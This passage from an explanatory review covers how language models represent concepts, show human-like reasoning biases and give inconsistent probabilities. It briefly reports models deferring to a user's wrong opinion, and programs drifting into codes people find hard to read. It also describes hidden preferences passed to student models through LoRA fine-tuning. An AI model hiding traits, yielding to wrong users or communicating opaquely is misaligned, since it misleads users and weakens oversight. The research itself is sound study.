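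If so, the lists work only with one machine's weights. A machine with different weights cannot use them any more than a person can, so they do not contain a fact about cats that people are too limited to read.

Nief and colleagues think that the effect is also more fragile than it first appeared. Their open models learned through LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of training that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For each table of weights W₀, the corrected table is

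W = W₀ + (α / r) BA

where B and A are two thin tables of new numbers, α sets the size of the correction, and r, the rank, determines how complicated it can be. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million weights, but at rank 8 the correction needs only 64,000 numbers.

The effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks. With a teacher that favored wolves, a student named wolves in 1% of its answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 9% before training. The effect peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and did not appear at any rank for dolphins. It disappeared when the team retrained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

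The effect also depended on a standard instruction that came before each list during training. It didn't mention animals, and it identified the student as Qwen, a model created by Alibaba Cloud. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test, the rank-32 student's score for wolves fell from 50% to 13%. When they switched the correction on only while the model processed the word "Qwen", most of the effect remained for cats and eagles. Switching it on everywhere except at that word nearly removed the effect.

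These results may not explain every case, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its training service adjusts them. But Nief and colleagues located where the hidden preference acts inside an open model, which nobody could have done by reading the numbers.

### Distinctions without a human concept

Pierucci and colleagues base their case on the difference between finding where something acts in a model and saying what it means. They use the term "xeno-representation" for a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which no adequate human concept exists. Researchers might be able to detect a xeno-representation and change the model's behaviour by altering it, but still be unable to say what it stands for.

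They begin by counting the possible states of a tiny network with 20 units, each either on or off. There are about a million. Any yes-or-no distinction between states amounts to a list of those that count as "yes", and the number of possible lists has more than 315,000 digits. The number of ways to fill a page with 3,000 characters from a set of 100 is about 10⁶⁰⁰⁰, which has only 6,001 digits. So hardly any of the distinctions have a description that fits on one page.

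If an idealised network had infinitely many states, people could not describe every distinction between them, even in principle. Every description people can write is finite, and all finite descriptions would fit in one numbered list, starting with the shortest. Each distinction separates a subset of the states from the rest, and the mathematician Georg Cantor proved that no numbered list can include every subset of an infinite set.

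This argument proves very little about trained models, because it applies equally to a thermostat. There are infinitely many temperatures between 10 and 30 degrees, and so more sets of temperatures than anyone could describe, but the thermostat uses only one of those sets, the temperatures below 20 degrees. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and point out that most of the distinctions they count would be arbitrary or noise, and that only experiments can show whether models use any distinctions that people have no concept for.

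The argument from infinity has another problem. A trained network is a finite description, because its weights and the rules for combining them fit in a computer file. Anyone could specify a distinction the network makes by pointing to the file and the relevant part of the calculation. So every distinction such a network can compute has a finite description. A description that runs to billions of numbers is hardly a human concept, but whether a shorter one exists depends on the network, and we can't determine that by counting.

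Pierucci and colleagues make a better argument about how researchers look for concepts inside models. To find out whether a model represents truth, for example, a researcher may label sentences as true or false and train a simple program to predict the labels from the model's activations. This method can find only distinctions that somebody has already thought of. Researchers therefore keep finding familiar concepts inside models, and learn little about what else the models represent.

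Pierucci and colleagues would look for unfamiliar patterns by starting from the model. A candidate must recur in different contexts, changing it must change the model's behaviour in a specific way, and attempts to say what it means must keep giving weak or inconsistent answers. Their examples are all hypothetical. In one, a feature inside the model responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. "Broken expectation" roughly describes all four, but the model might be tracking something more exact.

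Failing to find a description of a pattern is weak evidence that none exists. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, where English has only "blue", but an English speaker who has never needed the distinction can learn it in a minute. A distinction that a model makes might also lack a name only because nobody has needed one. It would be a difference in kind only if people still couldn't learn it after trying every available aid, and if Deutsch's universality argument is right, there are no such distinctions.

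Some newer tools could at least narrow the search for distinctions that people have no concept for. Pierucci and colleagues describe natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into a written description and then try to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Whatever is missing from the rebuilt version was lost when the activations were put into words. The missing part might include such distinctions, but it might equally be noise or something that a better description would have captured.

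### Do separately trained systems arrive at the same concepts?

There is evidence that separately trained models divide up the world in related ways, even if they form concepts freely. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. As Pierucci and colleagues summarise it, increasingly capable models tend towards a shared statistical picture of reality, even when they have learned different tasks from different types of data, such as text and images. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we perceive are shadows of a single underlying reality.

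Researchers can test this without knowing what any single activation means, by giving two models the same items and comparing which ones each model represents as similar. If both models place "cello" close to "violin" and far from "thunderstorm", they share those relations even if their activations have nothing else in common.

Fabian Gröger and colleagues have since challenged the strongest form of the hypothesis. Measures of similarity can be misleading when models differ in size, so they recalibrated the measures to allow for scale. Much of the evidence for overall convergence then weakened, but the models still agreed about which items were close neighbours. They call this more modest finding the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. For instance, two models might both put the cello next to the violin but disagree about whether musical instruments as a group are more like furniture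 or songs.

Comparisons with people also show a partial match. In 2025 Changde Du and colleagues repeatedly asked AI models which of three objects was the odd one out, drawing on a set of 1,854 objects. The researchers could explain the choices with 66 underlying dimensions, most of which people could interpret, and the objects fell into groups much like those that people form. The same year, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how people and language models rated thousands of words. The models' ratings were close to people's on features such as emotion, less close on sensory features, and least close on features that involve moving the body.

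Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they are likely to pick up human concepts. AlphaZero is a harder test, since it never saw a human game and nothing in its training rewarded it for playing like a person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts accurately from its activations. Many of these became readable at about the stage of training when its knowledge of openings was growing quickly. The game itself seems to lead any learner, human or machine, to certain ideas. But the researchers were looking for human concepts, so their result is compatible with the new ideas that Schut and colleagues found in the same program.

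The overlap may also shrink if developers train models for purposes that don't depend on human readers. Pierucci and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which programs learned to cooperate using their own code and succeeded nearly every time, although people found the code hard to interpret. Other programs started with ordinary English but drifted away from it when researchers rewarded them only for completing a task. Nothing in the training kept these codes easy to read, though people may still be able to work them out, as codebreakers have often done with other private codes.

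Agreement between models would not make their concepts understandable to people. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could converge on the same distinction without any person having a concept for it. Adversarial images are close to a real example. The same invisible alteration often fools networks with different designs and training sets, apparently because they have all learned the same features of the data, which people looking at the picture can't see.

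A stronger test for xeno-representations would combine the search Pierucci and colleagues propose with the lessons Schut and colleagues gave. Researchers would look for a distinction that several models share and that affects their behavior, then try to teach it to people through examples, with the help of instruments and written notes. A control group would study unrelated examples for just as long. If people learned to apply the distinction to new cases, they would have understood it at least as well as the grandmasters understood the bishop's detour, even if no one could put it into words.

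## Do machines reason without human biases?

AlphaZero trained without human games, so it could not copy human mistakes. Language models can, because they learn mostly from text people wrote, and usually also from people's ratings of their answers.

### Reasons to expect human biases, and reasons not to

*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) shows how easily a model can adopt a human bias. Researchers gave language models published reports of how people choose between gambles, then had the models make similar choices. One report described people with strong loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. With that report in its prompt, ChatGPT acted as if a loss counted about 1.5 times as much as a gain, so it would have refused a coin toss to win 140 euros or lose 100. With a report of weaker loss aversion, it accepted 51% more of the gambles.

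The models' loss aversion was about the same whether the report covered more than 10,000 people or fewer than 50. Ignoring sample size is a well-known human bias. But the models took the loss aversion from the text they were given, so the experiment does not show how much loss aversion they learn in training.

Human ratings can add biases as well. A rater who makes the conjunction error will give a good mark to an answer that contains it. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) cites a finding by Itzhak and colleagues that training a model to follow instructions can introduce new biases.

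However, models learn from textbooks that explain these errors, and developers also train them on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. A model that makes a typical human mistake about probability will score lower on these problems. A computer cannot check whether someone should have accepted a gamble, so this training may reduce errors in choices less than errors in calculations.

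A model may also have memorised the answers. Psychologists have used the same few puzzles for fifty years, and the solutions are widely available online. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test questions, or close variants, in the training data. Contamination can make a model look free of a bias that reappears when someone rewords the question.

### Early tests, and the pull of a believable conclusion

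In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3 a set of classic psychology problems and found several human-like errors. That year Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues tested a series of OpenAI models on questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a famous example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. The earlier models made such errors, but ChatGPT mostly avoided them. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) report that GPT-4 got more than 90% of the questions right.

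Errors in logic lasted longer. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, studied cases where the subject of an argument affects how well people judge its logic. They give two examples:

- All students read. Some people who read also write essays. Therefore some students write essays.
- All students read. Some people who read are professors. Therefore some students are professors.

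Neither argument is valid, because the readers who write essays, or who are professors, might not include any students. The two arguments have the same form, but people accept the first much more often because they believe its conclusion. In an older experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems, which the models could not have memorised, and gave them to people and to models including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. Both groups tended to call an argument valid when they found its conclusion believable, regardless of the logic. Problems that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the models.

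The team found a similar effect in the Wason selection task, a card puzzle. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over the D and the 7, since a D behind the 7 would break it. Most people pick the D, but many pick the 3 instead of the 7. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, because the need to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old is then obvious. Realistic rules helped the models too, though for two of the five the advantage could have been due to chance. The models were generally more accurate than the people on this task, but the rule's content affected them more.

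Relying on belief to judge an argument is sometimes justified. A valid argument from true premises cannot have a false conclusion. Someone who accepts that all students read and that some readers are professors, but knows that no student is a professor, can therefore reject the argument that some students are professors without analysing its form. A true conclusion is much weaker evidence that an argument is valid, because invalid arguments often have true conclusions. People and models mostly went wrong by accepting invalid arguments for things they already believed.

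*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites later studies that found the effect in newer models and in other types of logical inference. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition in which systems judged 960 syllogisms, which are short arguments like the two about students. The organisers lowered a system's score if believable conclusions swayed its answers.

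### Beliefs and preferences

A model can stop showing biases about facts while still showing them in its choices. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models from 2023 and 2024 on 16 questions from earlier experiments on people. Ten were about beliefs, such as estimating a probability, and had a right answer. The other six were about preferences, where no single choice is wrong but some combinations of choices are inconsistent.

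In one preference question, people imagine receiving $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and a coin toss for another $1,000 or nothing. Most people take the certain $500. In a second version, they imagine receiving $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and a coin toss to lose $1,000 or nothing. Most people choose the coin toss. In both versions, the certain option leaves them with $1,500 and the coin toss leaves them with either $1,000 or $2,000. People change their choice only because the question describes the same results as gains or as losses.

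Bini and colleagues asked each model each question 100 times. They classed each answer as rational, human-like (meaning irrational in the way most people are) or neither. The table shows, for each model, the number of questions on which most answers were of each type.

| Model | Human-like answers on preferences | Rational answers on beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 of 6 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
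| GPT-4 | 3 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 of 6 | 5 of 10 |

Larger and newer models were more rational about beliefs but more human-like in their preferences. Google's older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered only two of the ten belief questions correctly, and Anthropic's older Claude 2 gave human-like answers to only one of the six preference questions. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor made it modestly more rational on both types of question.

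Bini and colleagues suggest that human ratings pull a model's choices towards what people like, while more data and computation help it answer factual questions correctly. They did not test this. Memorisation could also explain both results, because the prompts used the psychologists' original questions. Articles about a probability puzzle usually give the correct answer, whereas articles about a choice between gambles mostly report what people chose. A model that remembered these articles would look rational on the puzzles and human on the gambles.

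### Forty-five models and eight biases

The largest of these studies, *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025), collected 2.8 million answers from 45 models. Psychologists helped write 220 scenarios to test for eight biases. The team filled in names and numbers to make 5,500 versions, then wrote each version at five levels of detail.

The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave biased answers in 17.8% of cases on average, and the worst, a very small model in Alibaba's Qwen series, did so in 57.3%. Larger models generally did better, though the gains levelled off above about 32 billion weights. Longer prompts had mixed effects. With the most detailed prompts, the share of answers that avoided availability bias (judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind) rose from 72% to 87%, but the models became more likely to explain people's behaviour by their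 character and ignore their circumstances.

The percentages are hard to interpret because Knipper and colleagues did not report how people answered the same scenarios. Someone who guesses between two options will pick the biased one about half the time, so the smallest model's 57% may mostly reflect a failure to understand the questions.

Some of their standards of rationality are also doubtful. In one example, the reader meets an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and boots and the other in a shirt and dress trousers, and has to say which is the therapist. Knipper and colleagues count it as biased to choose the person in dress trousers, because in their view either is equally likely. But clothes are evidence. Suppose that 40% of electricians would turn up in overalls and 10% in dress trousers, against 1% and 60% of therapists. The odds that the therapist is the one in dress trousers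 are then

(0.40 × 0.60) : (0.01 × 0.10) = 240 : 1

so the answer they count as unbiased breaks Bayes' rule. Models did worst on this bias, representativeness, and part of the reason may be that they were using the evidence correctly.

### Familiar puzzles in disguise

Avena and colleagues mention, in one sentence and without figures, that they repeated classic cognitive tests on the latest commercial models and no longer saw the errors that earlier studies had reported. They suspected that the models recognised the puzzles, so they made new ones.

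They tested eight models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, on 50 textbook exercises in probability and 20 problems with counterintuitive answers. The average score was 96% on the exercises and 59% on the counterintuitive problems, where the best model, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning, scored 84%. Some of the gap may come from harder calculations rather than bias, so the team's comparison of famous puzzles with disguised versions is more informative. The models solved most of the famous puzzles almost perfectly, but their scores fell by more than 20% on average when the story changed. The true effect may be larger, since stronger models sometimes recognized the disguised puzzles.

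One of the new problems is a twist on the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. The contestant should switch to the remaining door, because the first choice is right only a third of the time.

In the new version, two doors hide sheep and one hides a car, but the contestant wants one particular sheep, which belongs to a billionaire. The host does not know that this sheep is special. He opens one of the other doors that hides a sheep, choosing at random if there are two, and it turns out to be the ordinary one. There are three possibilities, each with a probability of 1/3 at the start:

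- The contestant picked the special sheep. The host then has to show the ordinary one.
- The contestant picked the ordinary sheep. The host would then have shown the special one, so this is ruled out.
- The contestant picked the car. The host then shows the ordinary sheep half the time.

The first case contributes 1/3 and the last 1/6, so the contestant already has the special sheep with a probability of 2/3 and should not switch. Several models answered "switch". They had learned the correct answer to the famous puzzle, which most people get wrong, and applied it to a version where that answer is incorrect.

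Avena and colleagues also added a wrong answer to each problem as if it were the user's opinion. Accuracy fell by 11% when the opinion was only a number, by 7% when it came with a faulty argument written by the researchers, and by 34% when the argument came from another model that had got the problem wrong. Step-by-step reasoning did not clearly protect against this effect.

Training on human approval rewards a model for pleasing people, so it may not escape the socially motivated thinking that Sotala described. But that cannot fully explain these results, because the user's opinion was equally wrong each time, and how much it misled the model depended heavily on the argument given. A plausible argument can mislead even someone with no interest in pleasing others.

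### Biases that run backwards

Psychologists often explain biases as the product of quick intuition, which slower thinking can correct. If reasoning models work in the same way, they should be less biased the longer they think. Kraishan tested this with seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each of 30 business scenarios came in a plain version and a version with something added to trigger a bias. The models chose an answer from a scale of 7 or 11 options, and the score was

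s = k × (average answer with the trigger − average answer without it) / (number of options − 1)

where k is 1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction typical of people. For example, if an irrelevant high number raises the average answer on an 11-point scale from 4 to 5.6, the score is 0.16.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Models' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Stay too close to a number they have just seen | +0.16 |
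| Availability | Judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind | −0.04 |
| Escalation of commitment | Persist with a failing project because they have already invested in it | −0.07 |
| Confirmation | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.14 |
| Framing | Choose differently when gains become losses in the wording | −0.34 |
| Loss aversion | Weigh losses more heavily than equal gains | −0.59 |

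Anchoring was the only bias that influenced the models in the same direction as people. Framing, or how a choice was worded, reliably influenced them in the opposite direction. The other negative scores are less certain because each bias had only five scenarios, and the loss aversion scenarios in particular gave very different results from one another.

A rational agent can get a negative score. Kraishan says the two versions of a scenario contain the same relevant information, so any shift is a response to something irrelevant. But he also says that an agent that simply maximised its average winnings would produce the negative score for loss aversion. If so, the two versions must differ in something relevant, and the models may have been right to answer them differently.

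Reasoning models did no better than similar models without reasoning. Their scores were on average 0.03 further from zero, a difference that could easily be chance. More reasoning did not reliably reduce bias either, but the models did not reason for long, even though Kraishan allowed them up to 8,192 tokens. GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged no more than 620. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 used more, and often exceeded the lowest limit. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a model that reasons for an hour.

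### How the results fit together

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. The models Bini and colleagues tested were well over a year old when their 2026 draft appeared, and many of the 45 in the Knipper study were small. Models also do better on familiar questions than on disguised ones, so a model can pass the classic tests and still fail new problems that use the same mathematics.

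The two studies also scored bias differently. Knipper and colleagues counted only answers biased in the human direction, so a model that overcorrected would have looked unbiased. In Kraishan's study, the same model would get a negative score. Reasoning models could therefore resist human framing effects, as Knipper and colleagues found, and still be influenced by the wording, as Kraishan found.

Most of these studies cannot show whether models are more or less biased than people. Knipper, Avena and Kraishan tested only machines, and Bini and colleagues took the human answers from the original experiments. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also relied on published human scores. By that measure, stronger models such as GPT-4o were less prone than people to most decision biases. But they did poorly on belief bias, the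 tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, and on the bias blind spot, the tendency to see oneself as less biased than others. All the models rated their own decision-making as more rational than people rate theirs.

Lampinen and colleagues did test people on the same problems as the models. So did Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *COGGYM*, a collection of 258 experiments that they ran on 50 models. Most of the experiments tested everyday judgements, such as who is to blame for an accident, rather than biases. The best model's answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers to text questions, whereas one group of people's answers accounted for about 93% of the variation in another's.

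Better reasoning does not seem to explain the gap between the models' answers and people's. In the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, people were right 79% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that could be chance. A model can therefore differ from people without being more rational than they are. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain much of the gap either. Gemini could name the original paper for 29 of 175 experiments, but the models' answers were not reliably closer to people's on the experiments they recognised.

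### When a bias is worth having

A bias may be reasonable when avoiding it would take more effort than it is worth, as further research would have for the shopper who stopped comparing phone contracts after an hour. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out this approach, called resource rationality, in 2020. According to *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026), it also predicts that people use the rules of thumb that come closest to the ideal answer for the least effort.

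A trade-off between accuracy and thinking time can explain anchoring, the effect of an irrelevant number on a person's estimate. Suppose a woman hears the number 100 and then has to estimate a quantity whose true value is 60. She starts at 100, and each minute of thought halves her error. If each unit of error costs her 1 euro and each minute costs 4 euros, the first three minutes are worth it, because they save 20, 10 and 5 euros. A fourth would save only 2.50 euros, so she stops at 65. If she had heard 20, she would have stopped at 55. The irrelevant number changes her answer by 10, but further thought would cost her more than it saved.

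A program whose time costs 1 cent a minute should continue for 11 minutes and answer 60.02. It would have almost no anchoring bias, but only because its time is cheap, so it would differ from humans only in degree.

However, the anchoring in Kraishan's models does not fit this explanation well, because it did not shrink when the models reasoned for longer. Telling them to restate the numbers in the question reduced it slightly in all five scenarios, though this too could be chance. If longer tests confirm the result, anchoring may have different causes in people and in models. People might stop adjusting too early, while models might have learned from human text that answers tend to be close to numbers already mentioned.

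The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer goes further than Lieder and Griffiths, arguing that ignoring some information can make a decision more accurate as well as faster, according to *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (2026). Suppose that restaurants' true ratings vary around 4 stars with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that a single review misses the true rating with a standard deviation of 1. Taking the review at face value gives an average squared error of 1, while ignoring it and always guessing 4 gives an error of only 0.25. Bayes' rule gives the review a weight of one-fifth and reduces the error slightly further, to 0.20, but it requires knowing both standard deviations.

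Rules like this work only in the right setting. A rule of thumb that works among honest neighbours may fail on a website with reviews designed to mislead. *CogBias* (2026) describes Gigerenzer's view that biases appear when people apply a rule outside the conditions that suit it. It adds that his side and Tversky and Kahneman's still disagree about how to interpret biases, though both accept that people depart from the ideal in laboratory tests.

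A machine without a human bias may also lack the protection that the bias gives. Suppose a man whose entire savings are 2,000 euros can toss a coin to win 2,200 or lose 2,000. The average result is a gain of 100 euros, so a machine that only maximised average winnings would tell him to play. A strong fear of losses would rightly stop him, because losing his savings would hurt him far more than winning 2,200 euros would help.

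## Do machines contradict themselves in ways people do not?

A machine could be free of anchoring and loss aversion and still contradict itself. It might give probabilities that cannot all be right, or solve a problem but fail when the same problem is reworded. Researchers can detect these contradictions without knowing the right answer, and the kinds they find may show whether machines make errors in the same way people do.

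### Bets that lose money whatever happens

Probabilities for related events must be consistent with each other. The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1, and, as in the Linda problem, if one event guarantees another, the first cannot be more probable than the second.

Suppose a system gives a probability of 0.60 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.55 that it won't. If it treats these as fair prices, it will pay 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 if it rains and 0.55 for a bet that returns 1 if it doesn't. It spends 1.15 and gets back 1, so it loses 0.15 whether or not it rains. If its probabilities were 0.40 and 0.50 instead, someone could buy both bets from it for 0.90 and collect 1.

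A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) builds on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a forecaster's probabilities are consistent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. Probabilities can pass this test and still be unrealistic, as when someone is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow.

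### Contradictions that people share

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two of Meta's LLaMA-2 models for the probability of events such as rainy or cold weather on a random day in England. They asked about single events and combinations separately, then checked whether the answers were consistent. For instance, the probability of "rainy or cold" must equal that of "rainy" plus that of "cold but not rainy".

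When people answer such questions, the two parts usually add up to too much, and the same was true of the models' answers. Larger models did better, but none was fully consistent.

One theory of the human pattern is that people judge a probability by calling a few cases to mind, then move the result towards one half because a few cases can mislead. Suppose a woman recalls eight days and adds two imaginary ones, one for the event and one against. If the probability underlying her memories is θ, her average answer will be

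0.8θ + 0.1

Say the underlying probabilities are 0.3 for rain, 0.2 for cold without rain, and 0.5 for either. Her answers will average 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, so the two parts add up to 0.60 rather than 0.50. Each answer is sensible by itself, but the sum of the parts includes the adjustment twice, while her answer for "either" includes it once.

When people judge the same probability repeatedly, their answers vary most near 0.5. Zhu and Griffiths asked the models each question five times and found the same pattern. They suggest that learning to predict text leads models to a calculation like the woman's. But a rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the recalled cases, fits the models' answers about as well. The pattern may therefore have different causes in people and models.

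### Ten checks for forecasters

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten checks to forecasts from eight language models. Some questions came from prediction websites and others were generated from news articles, and the models answered each one separately. A set of answers failed a check if it was at least as inconsistent as giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. The table shows how often o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, failed six of the checks.

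| What the probabilities must satisfy | Failures, website questions | Failures, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| A reworded question gets the same answer | 56% | 53% |
| If P guarantees Q, P is no more probable than Q | 27% | 18% |
| "P and Q" is no more probable than P or than Q, and high enough to fit with both | 24% | 23% |
| P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 65% | 57% |
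| P times "Q, given P" equals "P and Q" | 41% | 66% |

A forecaster that answered 50% to everything would pass the first two checks, so passing a single check is weak evidence of a forecaster's quality. Paleka and colleagues compared the results with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On the website questions, violations of the last rule in the table correlated at 0.92 with the Brier score. For negation, the correlation was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions. With all ten checks combined, it was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. Part of this correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

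Making forecasts consistent does not necessarily make them accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's forecasts to satisfy particular rules, but this did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency with other rules. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. A forecaster says a candidate has a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Moving both figures to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast, which was correct, less accurate.

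Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a small model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts before reconciling them. The model reduced violations by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. When they withheld the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%.

### Newer models

Yuan and colleagues corrected forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with web search. Before the correction, the probabilities it gave for an event and its negation typically added up to about 0.22 more or less than 1 (the square root of the average squared gap), a larger error than in the rain example. Yet Yuan and colleagues describe forecasting systems of this type as competitive with expert human forecasters.

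Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, found much smaller contradictions in newer models. One of his problems concerns a textile plant that may close. The model reads several news sources' reports about the plant, along with some of the sources' records of past accuracy, and has to work out whether a newspaper called the Gazette is careful or careless. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall chance is

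0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate query and compared the model's direct answer with the one its other answers implied. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The other five models had larger gaps, especially on problems that linked several claims and described the evidence in words such as "usually". But all seven mostly passed simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of all the possibilities add up to 1.

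Models that reasoned at greater length were not more consistent. DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900 tokens of reasoning per answer and GPT-6.1 Sol about 400, yet GPT-6.1 Sol had the smaller average gap. Within each model, answers with large gaps were two to five times as far from the truth as answers with small ones. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because when two estimates of the same probability are far apart, at least one must be wrong.

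GPT-5.1 probably did so much worse on negation partly because it searched the web again for each question and may have found different articles each time. Potash put everything the models needed in the prompt. A person who read one newspaper before the first question and another before the second might contradict himself too. GPT-5.1 is also an older model.

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on share prices. Each model received a share's returns over 60 days and estimated the chance that the next day's return would fall within various ranges. In one case, one model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to a small change in either direction. At those prices, a trader could buy bets on the fall and the rise for a total of 0.7833, sell a bet on a small change in either direction for 0.8167, and keep about 0.033 whatever happened.

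The profit that a trader could guarantee averaged 0.002 per unit staked against the most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and 0.199 against the least consistent, Mistral Small 3.2. The second figure is about a hundred times the first, whereas the models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The more consistent models still tended to be more accurate.

### Wrong answers that sound likely

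People also give contradictory probabilities, but some errors of language models seem to come from their training. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that a model trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task doesn't involve likelihood.

One test used a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When reversing the order of a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't.

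Suppose the coded letters, as the model processes them, favour an odd sentence over a common one by 10 to 1, but the common sentence is 100 times as likely to appear in text. A system that multiplies these odds will favour the common sentence by 10 to 1. This is a good way to read smudged handwriting, where the letters are in doubt, but in a cipher the letters determine the answer, so how common the sentence is should not matter.

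How common a task is can also affect whether a model gets it right. GPT-4 could multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. Someone working on paper would find the two calculations about equally hard.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Training for reasoning had reduced the effect but not removed it. The model did far better on rare tasks, scoring 99.9%, for instance, at making acronyms from the second letter of each word, compared with 100% for the usual first letter. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, and it used more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely.

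McCoy and colleagues concluded in 2023 that people should treat language models as a distinct type of system and not test them as if they were human. The arithmetic example supports this conclusion, because the model's difficulty depended on which sum people write down most often. The cipher errors are more like human mistakes, since people also read what they expect to see, which is why writers miss their own typing errors. However, a person decoding a cipher one letter at a time can mostly avoid such errors.

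In 2024, Olivia Macmillan-Scott and Mirco Musolesi gave language models classic tests of human bias and also reported mistakes unlike human ones. According to Avena and colleagues' summary, many wrong answers came from faulty calculation rather than the bias the puzzle usually triggers. In other cases a model reasoned correctly and then gave a wrong answer, or reasoned badly and gave the right one. On the bat-and-ball problem, for example, a model might work out that the ball costs 5 cents and then answer 15. People make arithmetic mistakes too, so the mismatch between reasoning and answer is better evidence of a difference.

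### When the wording changes

Rewording a question often changes a model's answer, as o1-mini's failures on the second check show. In 2023 Pouya Pezeshkpour and Estevam Hruschka found that reordering the options in multiple-choice questions could also greatly change language models' scores, including GPT-4's.

Even a remark with no bearing on the question can make forecasts less consistent. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes to the share-price questions they gave GPT-OSS-120B. One note mentioned that the user had drunk coffee that morning and another that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes made the forecasts more contradictory. One of the two notes that increased contradictions most gave the user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Anchoring could explain this. If the model gives two opposite events 0.50 each, and the note pulls both answers up to 0.55,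 the two probabilities no longer add up to 1.

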